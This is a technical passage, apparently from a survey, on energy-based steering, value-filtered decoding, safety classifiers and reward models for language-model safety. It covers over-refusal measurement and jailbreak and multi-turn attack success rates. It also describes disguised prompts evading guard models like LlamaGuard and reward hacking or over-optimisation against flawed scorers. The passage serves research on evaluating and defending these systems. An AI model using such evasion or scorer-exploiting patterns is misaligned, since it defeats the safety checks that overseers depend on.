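Here h⁺ is a good state, the sum runs over several bad states h⁻, and τ is 0.1. This is the ranking loss described earlier, with bad states in place of samples from the base model. If the good state has energy 0 and two bad states each have energy 0.1, the loss is 0.55. If the bad states each have energy 0.5 instead, the loss is only 0.013, so widening the gap further has little effect on training.

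With unlimited data, the loss gives E(h) = −τ · log( p_good(h) / p_bad(h) ) plus a constant, where p_good and p_bad are the densities of the good and bad states. The energy depends on the ratio of these densities, so a state that is rare in both sets can have a low energy. Jiang and colleagues instead interpret low energy as a high density of good states.

While the model writes, ELS changes its hidden states in the direction that lowers the energy:

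h′ = h − η · ∇E(h)

For example, if E(h) = h² in one dimension and h = 1, the gradient is 2, so a step with η = 0.1 moves h to 0.8 and lowers the energy from 1 to 0.64. A step with η above 1 would overshoot and raise the energy. The new state changes the probabilities of the next token.

The method section describes one gradient step per token in each selected layer, but the listed settings use 3 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 12 for Llama-2-7B. ELS adds no noise and doesn't accept or reject proposals, so its answers don't follow the target distribution.

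Jiang and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers the energy. They argue that low energy corresponds to good behaviour because training makes the good states the minima of the energy function. Only tests of the answers can show whether this is true. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model complied with. The harmless requests come from OR-Bench Hard, a set of 264 questions that look suspicious, and the harmful set has 512 requests.

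| Model | Harmless: before | Harmless: after | Harmful: before | Harmful: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 82.6 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 80.6 | 28.3 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 20.1 | 18.9 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, ELS led to about 67 more answers to harmless questions and 7 fewer to harmful ones. On Llama-2-7B, it led to about 168 more answers to harmless questions and 5 more to harmful ones. Changes of 5 or 7 answers out of 512 are too small to show that either model became safer or less safe.

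With Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer, a competing steering method, complied with 81.1% of harmless requests, nearly as many as ELS, but also with 13.5% of harmful ones. A system prompt with safety instructions reduced compliance with harmful requests to 2.3%, far lower than ELS did, but also reduced compliance with harmless ones to 41.0%. ELS left accuracy on 285 general-knowledge questions at 68.1% and increased the time per prompt from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

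Results were mixed against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks' success rate fell from 65.4% to 28.9% on one benchmark and from 67.5% to 20.7% on another, but only from 22.3% to 21.9% on a third.

### What refusal phrases measure

The main weakness of the ELS study is that it identifies refusals with a program that searches each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". The study used this method both to label the training data and to compute the compliance rates, so the same errors affect the scorer and its evaluation. An answer that begins "I'm sorry to hear about the wasps" and then gives good advice counts as a refusal, while an evasive answer that never addresses the nest counts as compliance.

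*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) describes another decoding method and provides evidence of how large these errors can be. In this method, a small model tuned for safety drafts tokens for a larger one, and the program tracks how often the two models agree over each run of seven tokens. Frequent agreement suggests a harmless request, so the program relies mainly on the large model. When agreement is low, it gives more weight to the small model and allows tokens to which only the small model assigns high probability.

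The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, as percentages. The attacker supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer for the model to continue. SafeDecoding steers the first few tokens with a safety-tuned copy of the model, while Deep-Align retrains the model to recover from harmful openings.

| Method | Successful attacks | False refusals, language-model judge | False refusals, phrase matching |
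|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.2 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| SafeDecoding | 34.6 | 28.4 | 65.6 |
| Deep-Align | 4.5 | 29.6 | 49.2 |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |

Phrase matching overstated false refusals for every method, by 7 to 37 points relative to the language-model judge. It made SafeDecoding look much worse than Deep-Align, although they scored about the same with the judge. The error differs between methods, so comparing two methods by phrase matching doesn't cancel it out.

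Wang and colleagues used a separate language model, Qwen-max, to judge whether attacks had succeeded. Their method greatly reduced successful attacks with almost no increase in false refusals. However, it lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems from 15.9% to 13.7% for Llama-2-7B and from 32.3% to 26.5% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

The ELS results are still informative despite relying on phrase matching. If ELS had only suppressed apologies, measured compliance would have risen on harmful requests too. Instead, compliance on those requests stayed roughly level or fell on four of the five models and rose by less than a point on Llama-2-7B, so the energy probably distinguishes between harmful and harmless requests. It is unknown how many of the additional answers are useful. Having people label a few hundred answers from before and after steering would give a much better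 estimate.

The labels on the training prompts also need checking. The paper's example of a harmless prompt is a request for ways to infiltrate a network and distribute patients' private health information. If this is a labelling error in the data and not a misprint in the paper, helping with that request was an example of good behaviour in training. When the researchers trained the energy on 2,000 prompts from a different collection, harmless compliance was 83.7% and harmful compliance was 10.7%, so the main result doesn't depend on the medical prompts. General-knowledge accuracy fell by 1.4 points in that version.

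### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, tried to limit how often steering changes an answer that was already safe. Their method uses the value function h(x), here the probability that the base model will finish x safely. At each step, it removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

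q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Z_c(x) if h(xt) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

where Z_c(x) is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Among all next-token distributions that avoid values below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It differs from conditioning on safety. If two tokens are equally likely and have values of 0.6 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 leaves them equally likely, while conditioning gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

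If the values are exact, and at least one token always passes, the filter never makes the model less safe on average. There is also a bound on needless interventions. Let h₀ be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Among its safe answers to that prompt, the share that the filter would interrupt is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − h₀)/h₀

For h₀ = 0.9, the bound is 11% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2.

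The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − h)/h, which change as the answer grows. Suppose h starts at 0.9, and the next token takes it to 1 with probability 0.8 or to 0.5 with probability 0.2. Of every 90 safe answers, 80 take the first route, where the odds become 0, and 10 take the second, where they become 1. The average is 10/90, which equals the starting odds of 0.1/0.9. Among answers that end safely, the average odds always stay at their starting value. Since the odds are also never negative, Ville's inequality implies that, among these answers, they reach k times their starting value with probability at most 1/k.

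Value estimates have errors in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c from data. They collected answers that the base model had written and a judge had labelled safe, and recorded the lowest estimated value in each. They then chose the highest c that would interrupt at most about a fraction α of these answers. With 860 safe answers and α = 5%, at most 42 may have a lowest value below c. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees that the average rate of needless interventions on new prompts of the same kind is at most α, however poor the estimates are.

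The guarantee doesn't cover how many unsafe answers the filter misses. It also holds only on average over prompts. If 2% of prompts were in a particular dialect, the filter could interrupt every safe answer to them and stay within a 5% limit. A developer could prevent this by calibrating separately for each group, if there were enough labelled answers from each.

In the experiments, a small network trained on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt, estimated values from the base model's hidden states. At each step, the program drew up to 40 candidate tokens and kept the first that passed the threshold. If none passed, it used the candidate with the highest value. The table gives percentages for one setting of the method on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. The base model gave safe answers to 84% of the prompts.

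| Limit on needless interventions, α | Safe answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 |
| 45% | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| 65% | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 85% | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 |

At the strictest limit on changes to safe answers, the filter didn't make answers safer. Raising safety to 93.5% required a limit that let the filter change almost half of the safe answers. Many of those changes may have done little harm, because helpfulness fell by only 5 points between the 5% and 45% limits, with a standard error of 3.5 points on each figure. The helpfulness score can also fall because answers became safer, since the judge counted help with a crime as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers avoids most of this problem, and the researchers found no significant decline on those answers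 with their method.

They compared the filter with three other methods that used the same value estimates. ARGS adds a weighted value to each token's probability and picks the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens using a threshold that changes as the answer gets longer. The third, a version of controlled decoding, multiplies token probabilities by exp(λh). Exact conditioning multiplies them by h itself, so the experiment doesn't show how the filter compares with exact conditioning.

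The filter's answers were the most similar to the base model's at a given level of safety. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness roughly matched or beat the other methods' on two datasets but had no advantage on the third. The other methods changed every answer, but this comparison favours the filter because it keeps the base model's original token whenever that token passes. Even a second sample from the unmodified base model would usually differ from the first.

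When the researchers added random noise to the values, the filter was still safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, although many of the differences were within the margin of error.

The weakest part of the evidence is again the judge. The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the training answers and scored the results. The researchers agreed with 91.4% of the 280 verdicts they checked, after revising the judge's instructions to improve agreement. The 8.6% disagreement rate is nearly as large as the 9.5-point improvement in safety, from 84% to 93.5%. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both roles, the filter will have learned to produce answers that the judge wrongly scores as safe.

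The value estimates were also less reliable early in an answer, when steering could help most. On BeaverTails, another set of safety prompts, the network identified 53% of unsafe answers from their first quarter and 71% from their second. Some interventions made answers worse. In one example, the base model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered model began to describe how to build one.

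### A test protocol

These studies suggest a procedure for testing an energy function before relying on it:

1. Write down the rule, have at least two people label a few hundred of the base model's answers, and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, make the rule clearer before training anything.
2. Check the sampler against exact samples at the largest strength for which rejection sampling is practical.
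3. Generate answers from the constrained model and have people label a sample, including low-energy answers. Include extra answers that an independent judge considers suspicious, then reweight the results so that the extra answers don't inflate the violation rate.
4. Test matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests that use similar words. Have people or an independent judge decide what counts as a refusal, and score helpfulness only on safe answers.
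5. Report false refusals and quality separately for different topics, dialects and groups.
6. Repeat the test at several strengths, and compare the results with those of a safety prompt and of best-of-n with the same amount of computation. Score all the answers with the same version of the judge.

The sample must be large enough to support the claim. Finding no violations in 300 independent answers shows, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 1%. Random samples of this size can't provide much assurance for a rule against rare but severe harm, so the test also needs prompts designed to cause violations.

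### Harm spread over several answers

An energy function that scores answers one at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Someone could ask what a wasps' nest is made of, then which household liquids burn fastest, and then how to light a bonfire from a distance. Each answer could have an energy of zero, so their sum would also be zero, although together they explain how to burn the nest. Detecting this harm requires an energy function that takes the whole conversation as input. Even that function can change only the next answer, because the user has already read the earlier ones.

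The ELS study includes a test of this kind. In one sample conversation, a supposed journalist asks how language reinforces stereotypes, describes people mocking a disabled colleague, and then asks for more phrases that demean disabled people. A hidden state depends on the earlier conversation as well as the current answer, so an energy function on hidden states could in principle respond to how the requests develop.

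Jiang and colleagues tested 50 harmful goals with ten attack plans each, over three turns. Fewer attacks succeeded against ELS than against the other methods. The test measured whether existing attacks transfer to the steered model, and these are easier to withstand than attacks adapted to the defence. In a second test, with 60 conversations, GPT-4o-mini scored how well the model recognised unsafe content, but a model can recognise a risk and still give a harmful answer.

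Other rules concern patterns across many users. A chatbot might recommend a pest controller to people in wealthy areas and insecticide to everyone else, with proper safety instructions in every case. Each answer would pass a safety check, and the unequal treatment would show up only in a comparison of many answers to matched prompts. Correcting it would require a constraint on how often each kind of answer appears, like the one Khalifa and colleagues placed on the share of biographies about women.

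## How energy functions fail on text unlike their training data

An energy function can pass the test protocol in the previous section and fail a month later, because the tests cover only one base model and one set of prompts. The texts it has to score will change if the developer replaces the base model or if users bring new topics, languages, dialects or disguised requests. Even without these changes, the sampler alters the mix of texts because it favours low energies, including those that are low by mistake.

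### A new base model

Some energy functions are specific to one base model. Noise-contrastive estimation gives E(y) = −log(p_d(y)/p(y)), where p_d is the distribution of the wanted texts, so the energy corrects the errors of a particular model p. With a new base model p′, the same energy gives a distribution proportional to p_d(y) · p′(y)/p(y), which generally differs from p_d. Suppose the old model wrote chatty replies twice as often as the pest controllers who supplied the wanted texts, so the energy halves the weight of those replies. If the new model already writes chatty replies at the right rate, the energy will make them too rare. An energy of −log P(safe | y) avoids this problem in principle, because an answer's safety doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but the classifier may have learned to recognise only the old model's unsafe answers.

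In 2020, Bakhtin and colleagues measured such effects by testing how well their energy functions told human text from machine text in three collections. A generator of the same design, trained on each collection, wrote the machine text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
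| News | 60.6 | 88.4 | 65.5 |
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| All three | 90.4 | 88.5 | 80.9 |

Training on all three collections solved the problem for those three. Training on two of them barely helped with the third, where accuracy was at most 2.8 points higher than with training on the better of the two alone.

Networks trained to detect machine text lost less accuracy when the generator was new than when the text came from a new collection. On Wikipedia text, a network trained against a transformer's output scored 87.9% on that kind of output and 86.5% on a convolutional network's. A network trained against the convolutional network's output scored 92.9% on that kind of output and 81.2% on the transformer's. The hardest test used web pages and GPT-2's output, both new to the network, and accuracy was 55% to 66% when GPT-2 sampled freely. After further training on web pages and text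 from the smallest GPT-2, the network scored at least 90% on the three larger versions. These models are much smaller than current ones, and detecting machine text is a different task from detecting harm.

The same energy functions also gave random text a lower energy than real text. In one machine-written passage, Bakhtin and colleagues used the gradient to choose five word replacements, such as "Health" for "graduating", and the energy fell by 0.77, enough for the passage to be classified as human-written. But its perplexity under the generator rose from 20.8 to 117.3. Even if that figure covers only the 40 generated tokens, the edits made the passage about 10³⁰ times less likely, while the lower energy offset this by a factor of only 2.2. The base model therefore keeps this nonsense out of the target distribution until λ reaches about 90. It does not protect against mistakes on fluent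 text, such as a low energy for the insecticide answer.

More recent reward models have similar weaknesses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence. In one experiment it describes, Levine and colleagues replaced some of the words in the answers with random words, and a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. In another, Lin and colleagues tested implicit reward models, which derive a score from the probabilities of a preference-tuned model. Accuracy fell by up to 7% when a different model wrote the answers.

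Energy functions on hidden states, like the one in Energy Landscape Steering, are tied even more closely to one model, since an update can change what every coordinate means. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates by adding noise to the embeddings that safety classifiers take as input. The classifiers broke down at a drift of 1% to 2%. Their average confidence could stay at 70% to 75% while their balanced accuracy was close to chance, so monitoring confidence wouldn't reveal the failure. Real updates are not random noise, so the threshold may not apply to them, but a developer still needs freshly labelled examples after each update to find out whether it caused a failure.

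### New prompts

Disguised requests cause the largest measured drops in detection. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the guard model LlamaGuard-8B 100 unsafe requests in plain English, and it caught 72. When they disguised the same requests in three different ways, it caught 50, 20 and 12. If an energy function relies on such a classifier, most of the disguised requests get an energy close to zero, so the constraint has almost no effect on them. Scoring the answer as well should help, because advice to pour petrol on a nest is easy to recognise however the user asked for it, but the answer can be disguised too.

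Ordinary changes in data can do almost as much damage. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, reports that a classifier for unsafe model output scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test data. The entrants replaced it with two simpler checks, for whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused. They counted an output as safe if the request was harmless or the model refused. This rule scored 0.66 and took third place. It would count the insecticide answer as safe, because asking how to get rid of wasps is harmless.

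*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) notes that multilingual benchmarks have shown that guardrails often perform worse outside English. The loss can be small. In Levine and colleagues' experiment, translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, a smaller drop than the random words caused.

Sometimes a scorer ranks new texts well but gives them inaccurate probabilities. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained small classifiers on a model's hidden states with one safety dataset and tested them on three others. The classifiers transferred fairly well, but at the old cut-off of 0.5 they flagged many harmless texts along with most of the unsafe ones. With E = −log P(safe), a harmless answer to which such a classifier assigns P(safe) = 0.3 loses 70% of its weight at λ = 1. Recalibrating on labelled samples of the new texts can correct the probabilities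 but not a wrong ranking.

Training that makes a scorer account for the whole text may help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) argues that guard models trained only to predict a label learn shortcuts and become overconfident. Its alternative, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how well the text fits each label, so every token contributes to training. It had the best average rank on seven held-out safety benchmarks, with an expected calibration error of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. In mathematics, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared value models that write out their reasoning with ones that output only a number. The advantage of written reasoning grew with distance from the training data. On the AIME24 competition problems, written reasoning more than halved the squared error.

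### How the sampler multiplies rare mistakes

Suppose an energy function assigns the same energy to 999 of every 1,000 drafts but mistakenly assigns an energy 5 units lower to the remaining one, which is unsafe. This error is hard to notice in the base model's drafts. In the target distribution, the unsafe draft's weight grows by a factor of exp(5λ), so its share is 13% at λ = 1 and 96% at λ = 2. Best-of-16 would return it only 1.6% of the time.

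The problem is harder to notice when the scorer is right about most unsafe drafts. Suppose 69.9% of drafts are safe with energy 0, 30% are unsafe with energy 1, and 0.1% are unsafe with energy −5. The last column of the table shows the results if energy can't fall below zero, so that the wrongly scored drafts have energy 0.

| λ | Safe | Unsafe and wrongly scored | Average energy | Safe, with a floor at zero |
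|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 69.9% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 1.4% | 0.14 | 79.3% |
| 0.7 | 79.3% | 3.8% | −0.02 | 82.3% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 15.5% | −0.66 | 86.3% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 96.8% | −4.84 | 94.4% |

Without the floor, the share of safe outputs peaks just below λ = 0.7 and then falls sharply, while the average energy improves throughout. A developer who chose a setting by average energy alone would pick the worst one in the table.

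The floor works because exp(−λE) can't exceed one if E is never negative. Then

q(y) = p(y) · exp(−λE(y)) / Z ≤ p(y) / Z

so no text's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/Z. In this example Z never falls below 0.7, and the share of wrongly scored drafts can't rise above 0.14%. An energy of −log P(safe) has this floor automatically. The negative logit of the same classifier doesn't.

A floor on the energy helps only if good answers already have energies close to it. In the first example, adding 5 to every energy would make them all non-negative without changing the target distribution. Z would then be 0.0077 at λ = 1, and 1/Z would be 129, so the same rise from 0.1% to 13% would still be possible. For the same reason, cutting off a preference-trained energy at zero is arbitrary unless something fixes the zero point for each prompt.

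The limit is also weakest on the most dangerous prompts. Suppose 99.8% of the drafts for a manipulative prompt are unsafe and a hard ban removes them. Half of the remaining 0.2% are safe, and the other half are unsafe drafts that the classifier passes by mistake. Z is then 0.002, so shares can grow 500-fold, and half of the answers that users receive are unsafe.

Most evidence that bounded scores help comes from training. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe work by Fu and colleagues in which bounded, centred rewards made a reward model's flaws harder to exploit. They also describe another method, which caps the reward for each step of reasoning. However, a capped score can't distinguish between answers that would otherwise score above the cap.

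### Measured over-optimisation

The best-known study of this effect is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Having people rate enough answers would cost too much, so experiments of this kind use one fixed reward model as a stand-in for true quality and train smaller reward models on its preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) interprets the gap between the smaller model's score and the fixed model's score as a measure of how far answers exploit the smaller model's errors.

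Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the same effect without any training of the language model. Part of their analysis gives a useful rule for choosing λ. If R(y) is an answer's true quality, differentiating its average under the target distribution gives

d/dλ (average of R) = −Cov(R, E)

where Cov is the covariance over texts from the target at the current λ. Raising λ improves quality only as long as lower energy still goes with higher quality among the answers the constrained model is producing now. A good correlation on the base model's drafts establishes this only at λ = 0.

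True quality can rise, fall and rise again as the strength increases, contrary to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score are good, as are the top 0.1%, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. The theorem needs a further condition, such as true quality having at most one turning point as the score improves. A developer should therefore test a wide range of strengths instead of stopping at the first peak.

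In one set of experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons scored them. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. True quality often rose and then fell as the number of drafts, n, increased, and tuning n or λ avoided the fall. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was zero. In a simulation where the scorer was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 drafts.

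Lowering λ therefore helps, but choosing its value requires some trustworthy scores, and a value that is right for ordinary prompts may be wrong for others. The manipulative prompt about the wasps' nest needed a λ of about 3.8, and at that strength almost all the outputs obtained with the scorer in the table would be ones it had misjudged.

Over-optimisation can also occur when a model revises its work in response to a judge. Liu, Xu and colleagues report a finding by Pan and colleagues that the judge's score could keep rising over repeated revisions while the true quality of the work fell.

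This failure doesn't always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on rewards from a calibrated judge, and compared the rewards with an answer key that the judge never saw. Over 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit the judge. However, the run was short, and tasks with an answer key are easier to judge than requests for advice.

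### RewardHackBench and a way to repair reward models

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested which flaws reward models overlook. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then introduced one flaw into each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

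Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs in the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Larger models didn't always do better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, while one with 3 billion scored 82.8%. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one model preferred the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs and another in 40.0%, both worse than guessing. The insecticide answer has this kind of flaw. With either of these models as the energy function, a higher λ would probably make such omissions more common.

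The benchmark measures only which answer scores higher. The damage in sampling also depends on how much higher it scores, as the example with 5 units showed, so two models with the same benchmark score could behave very differently at λ = 2.

HARVE is a repair that needs no retraining. These reward models compute their score as w · h, where h is the hidden state at the end of the answer and w is a fixed vector. HARVE takes the pairs that fooled the model and, for each kind of flaw, averages the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers. It then subtracts from w the part that lies along these directions, multiplied by a strength α:

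w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space that the directions span. For example, let w = (3, 4) and let the flaw move h by (1, 0). The flaw originally adds 3 points. With α = 1 it adds nothing, and with α = 1.25 it costs 0.75 points. The researchers chose an α above 1 for all eight models, so the edit penalises these directions instead of merely ignoring them.

They applied the repair to the three or four professional kinds of flaw on which each model did worst. Accuracy on those rose by an average of 21.1 points in the paper's summary, or about 24 in its results for individual models. Either way, HARVE did much better than fine-tuning on the same examples. On the remaining kinds of flaw, five models improved and three got slightly worse. Seven of the eight also improved on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, although the researchers had consulted its scores when choosing α. The exception,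 a 1.8-billion-parameter model, scored 2.5 and 5.5 points lower on RM-Bench's two safety tests.

HARVE removes only flaws that somebody has already identified and illustrated with examples. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't use the edited models for sampling or training, so it isn't known whether a sampler would find other mistakes.

### Ensembles and retraining

An ensemble combines several scorers so that a mistake by one matters less. Suppose five energy functions score the 1-in-1,000 draft, and only one gives it an energy 5 units too low. Averaging reduces the error to 1 unit, and the draft's share is 0.3% at λ = 1 and 0.7% at λ = 2, instead of 13% and 96%. Using the highest of the five energies would remove the error, but it would also penalise any good answer to which even one scorer gave too high an energy. Neither method helps if all five make the same error, as scorers trained on the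 same labels often do. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Retraining on the sampler's outputs addresses shared mistakes because they appear more often there than in the base model's drafts. A developer who labels 500 drafts from the base model has a 61% chance of seeing no example of the 1-in-1,000 error. With 50 outputs from the target at λ = 1, that chance is about 0.1%.

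*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version that needs no new labels. As the language model changes during training, the method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't add information about answers that the original data lack, and it relies on few examples when the shift is large. If 5 of 5,000 labelled drafts contain the 5-unit error, the effective sample size at λ = 2 is about 5.5.

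Yang and colleagues retrained guard models on disguised prompts, one prompt at a time. Their own 137-million-parameter model reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard. When it learned ten disguises one after another, it caught on average 98% to 100% of new prompts with the disguise it had just learned. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85%. These results show that a guard model can learn a known disguise quickly, but they don't show that it will recognise the next one. The researchers also knew that every prompt used for retraining was an attack. In practice, some suspicious prompts are harmless, and retraining on them as attacks would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

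### Flagging unfamiliar text

If a program could tell that a text is unlike the training data, it could ignore the scorer and return a fixed refusal or ask a person. One common signal is also called an energy score, although it measures unfamiliarity and not whether a text is wanted. For a classifier with logits f₁, f₂, … it is

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … )

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar input. Logits of 5 and 0 give the first label a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 1 and −4, but the energy scores are −5.0 and −1.0. The score therefore contains information that the probability loses. However, ordinary classifier training depends only on the differences between logits, so nothing in it directly makes the common level track familiarity.

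Yang and colleagues added a training term to separate ordinary prompts from attacks by their energy score, then compared several detectors on 1,050 disguised prompts and 954 ordinary ones. The energy score did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's internal representation lies from the average of the training texts, adjusted for their spread. The Mahalanobis detector caught 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were flagged correctly. The training term had used 17,176 other attack prompts, so the disguises may not have been entirely new to the model.

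Those figures imply false alarms on about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one user prompt in 1,000 were disguised, only about one in 37 flagged prompts would be, so refusing every flagged prompt would mean refusing mostly ordinary ones.

Other scores called "energy" can behave differently. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) builds an energy score from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into simpler features. This score detected unfamiliar text at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

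A distance score can fail to detect harmful text that looks ordinary. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that such a score ranked a hateful text as stranger than a harmless one of similar length only 44.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same features. A group's average squared distance from the reference point is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre, so a group with an off-centre mean can still score as more normal if its spread is small. For example, if harmless texts have a centre at distance 0 and a spread of 9, they average 9. If hateful texts have a squared centre distance of 4 and a spread of 3, they average 7 and look more normal. Saghir found this pattern for hateful and toxic text, but the same score ranked jailbreak prompts and spam in the right direction.

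Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. In Saghir's tests, one method scored 0.919 at detecting spam (0.5 is chance), but only 0.530 when the spam and normal messages had similar lengths. Detectors of unfamiliar text are therefore most useful against disguises that make a prompt look strange. The insecticide answer is short, polite and in plain English, so these detectors would probably miss it.

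## Energy functions compared with safety classifiers and reward models

Energy functions, safety classifiers and reward models share most of the weaknesses described so far, because the same network can serve as any of the three. They differ mainly in their training data and in how a program uses the score.

### One network, three uses

A common design replaces a language model's next-token scoring layer with one that outputs a single number, z. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues describe several ways to train such a network. The usual classifier loss is used for pass-or-fail labels, the Bradley–Terry loss for preferences between answers, and squared error for numerical ratings. A developer can then use z as the logit of a safety classifier, as a reward, or as a negative energy.

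Suppose z is 2 for the pest controller answer and −1 for the insecticide answer. If z is a logit, the answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27 of being safe, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 blocks the insecticide answer. Using E = −log P(safe) with λ = 1 divides the insecticide answer's probability, relative to the pest controller answer's, by 3.3. Using z as the reward with β = 1 divides it by 20.

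The table shows the usual practice for each, although developers often mix them.

| | Safety classifier | Reward model | Energy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Texts labelled safe or unsafe | Pairs of answers with the better one marked, or ratings | Any of these, or wanted texts and samples from the base model; a written rule needs none |
| Meaning of the score | Probability that a judge would call the text safe | How much better one answer is than another to the same prompt | Logarithm of the factor that divides an answer's weight at λ = 1 |
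| Bounds | 0 and 1 | Usually none | None in general, but −log P(safe) can't fall below 0 |
| Main use | Blocks answers | Trains the model or picks among drafts | Reweights answers |
| Extra computation per answer | One scoring pass or less | None after training; n drafts for best-of-n | From one or two drafts to thousands |
| If no draft is safe | Fixed refusal | A trained model answers anyway; best-of-n returns the best-scored draft | A soft penalty returns an unsafe draft; a hard ban returns nothing |

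### Blocking uses levels, reweighting uses differences

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail as a filter that accepts or rejects an answer after the model has written it. Such a filter depends on the absolute level of the score, while reweighting depends only on how answers to the same prompt score relative to each other, which can be an advantage. Suppose a suspicious word in the prompt makes a classifier halve P(safe) for every answer, so that a good answer falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and a bad one from 0.1 to 0.05. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would block both. Reweighting would still favor the good answer by nine to one, because the halving cancels.

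An unsafe prompt can lead a classifier to label a safe answer unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and had guard models classify the answer. Replacing the safe prompt with the unsafe one raised the share of answers labeled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The share barely changed for two guard models that use separate instructions for prompts and answers.

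Ignoring the absolute level becomes dangerous when nearly every draft is unsafe. Suppose a classifier passes every safe answer and misses 1% of unsafe ones. The table compares three policies on the ordinary wasp question, where 45% of drafts are unsafe, and on the manipulative prompt, where 99.9% are.

| Policy | Ordinary: refusals | Ordinary: unsafe answers | Manipulative: refusals | Manipulative: unsafe answers |
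|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the first draft fails | 44.6% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| Try up to four drafts, then refuse | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 3.9% |
| Redraw until a draft passes | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 90.9% |

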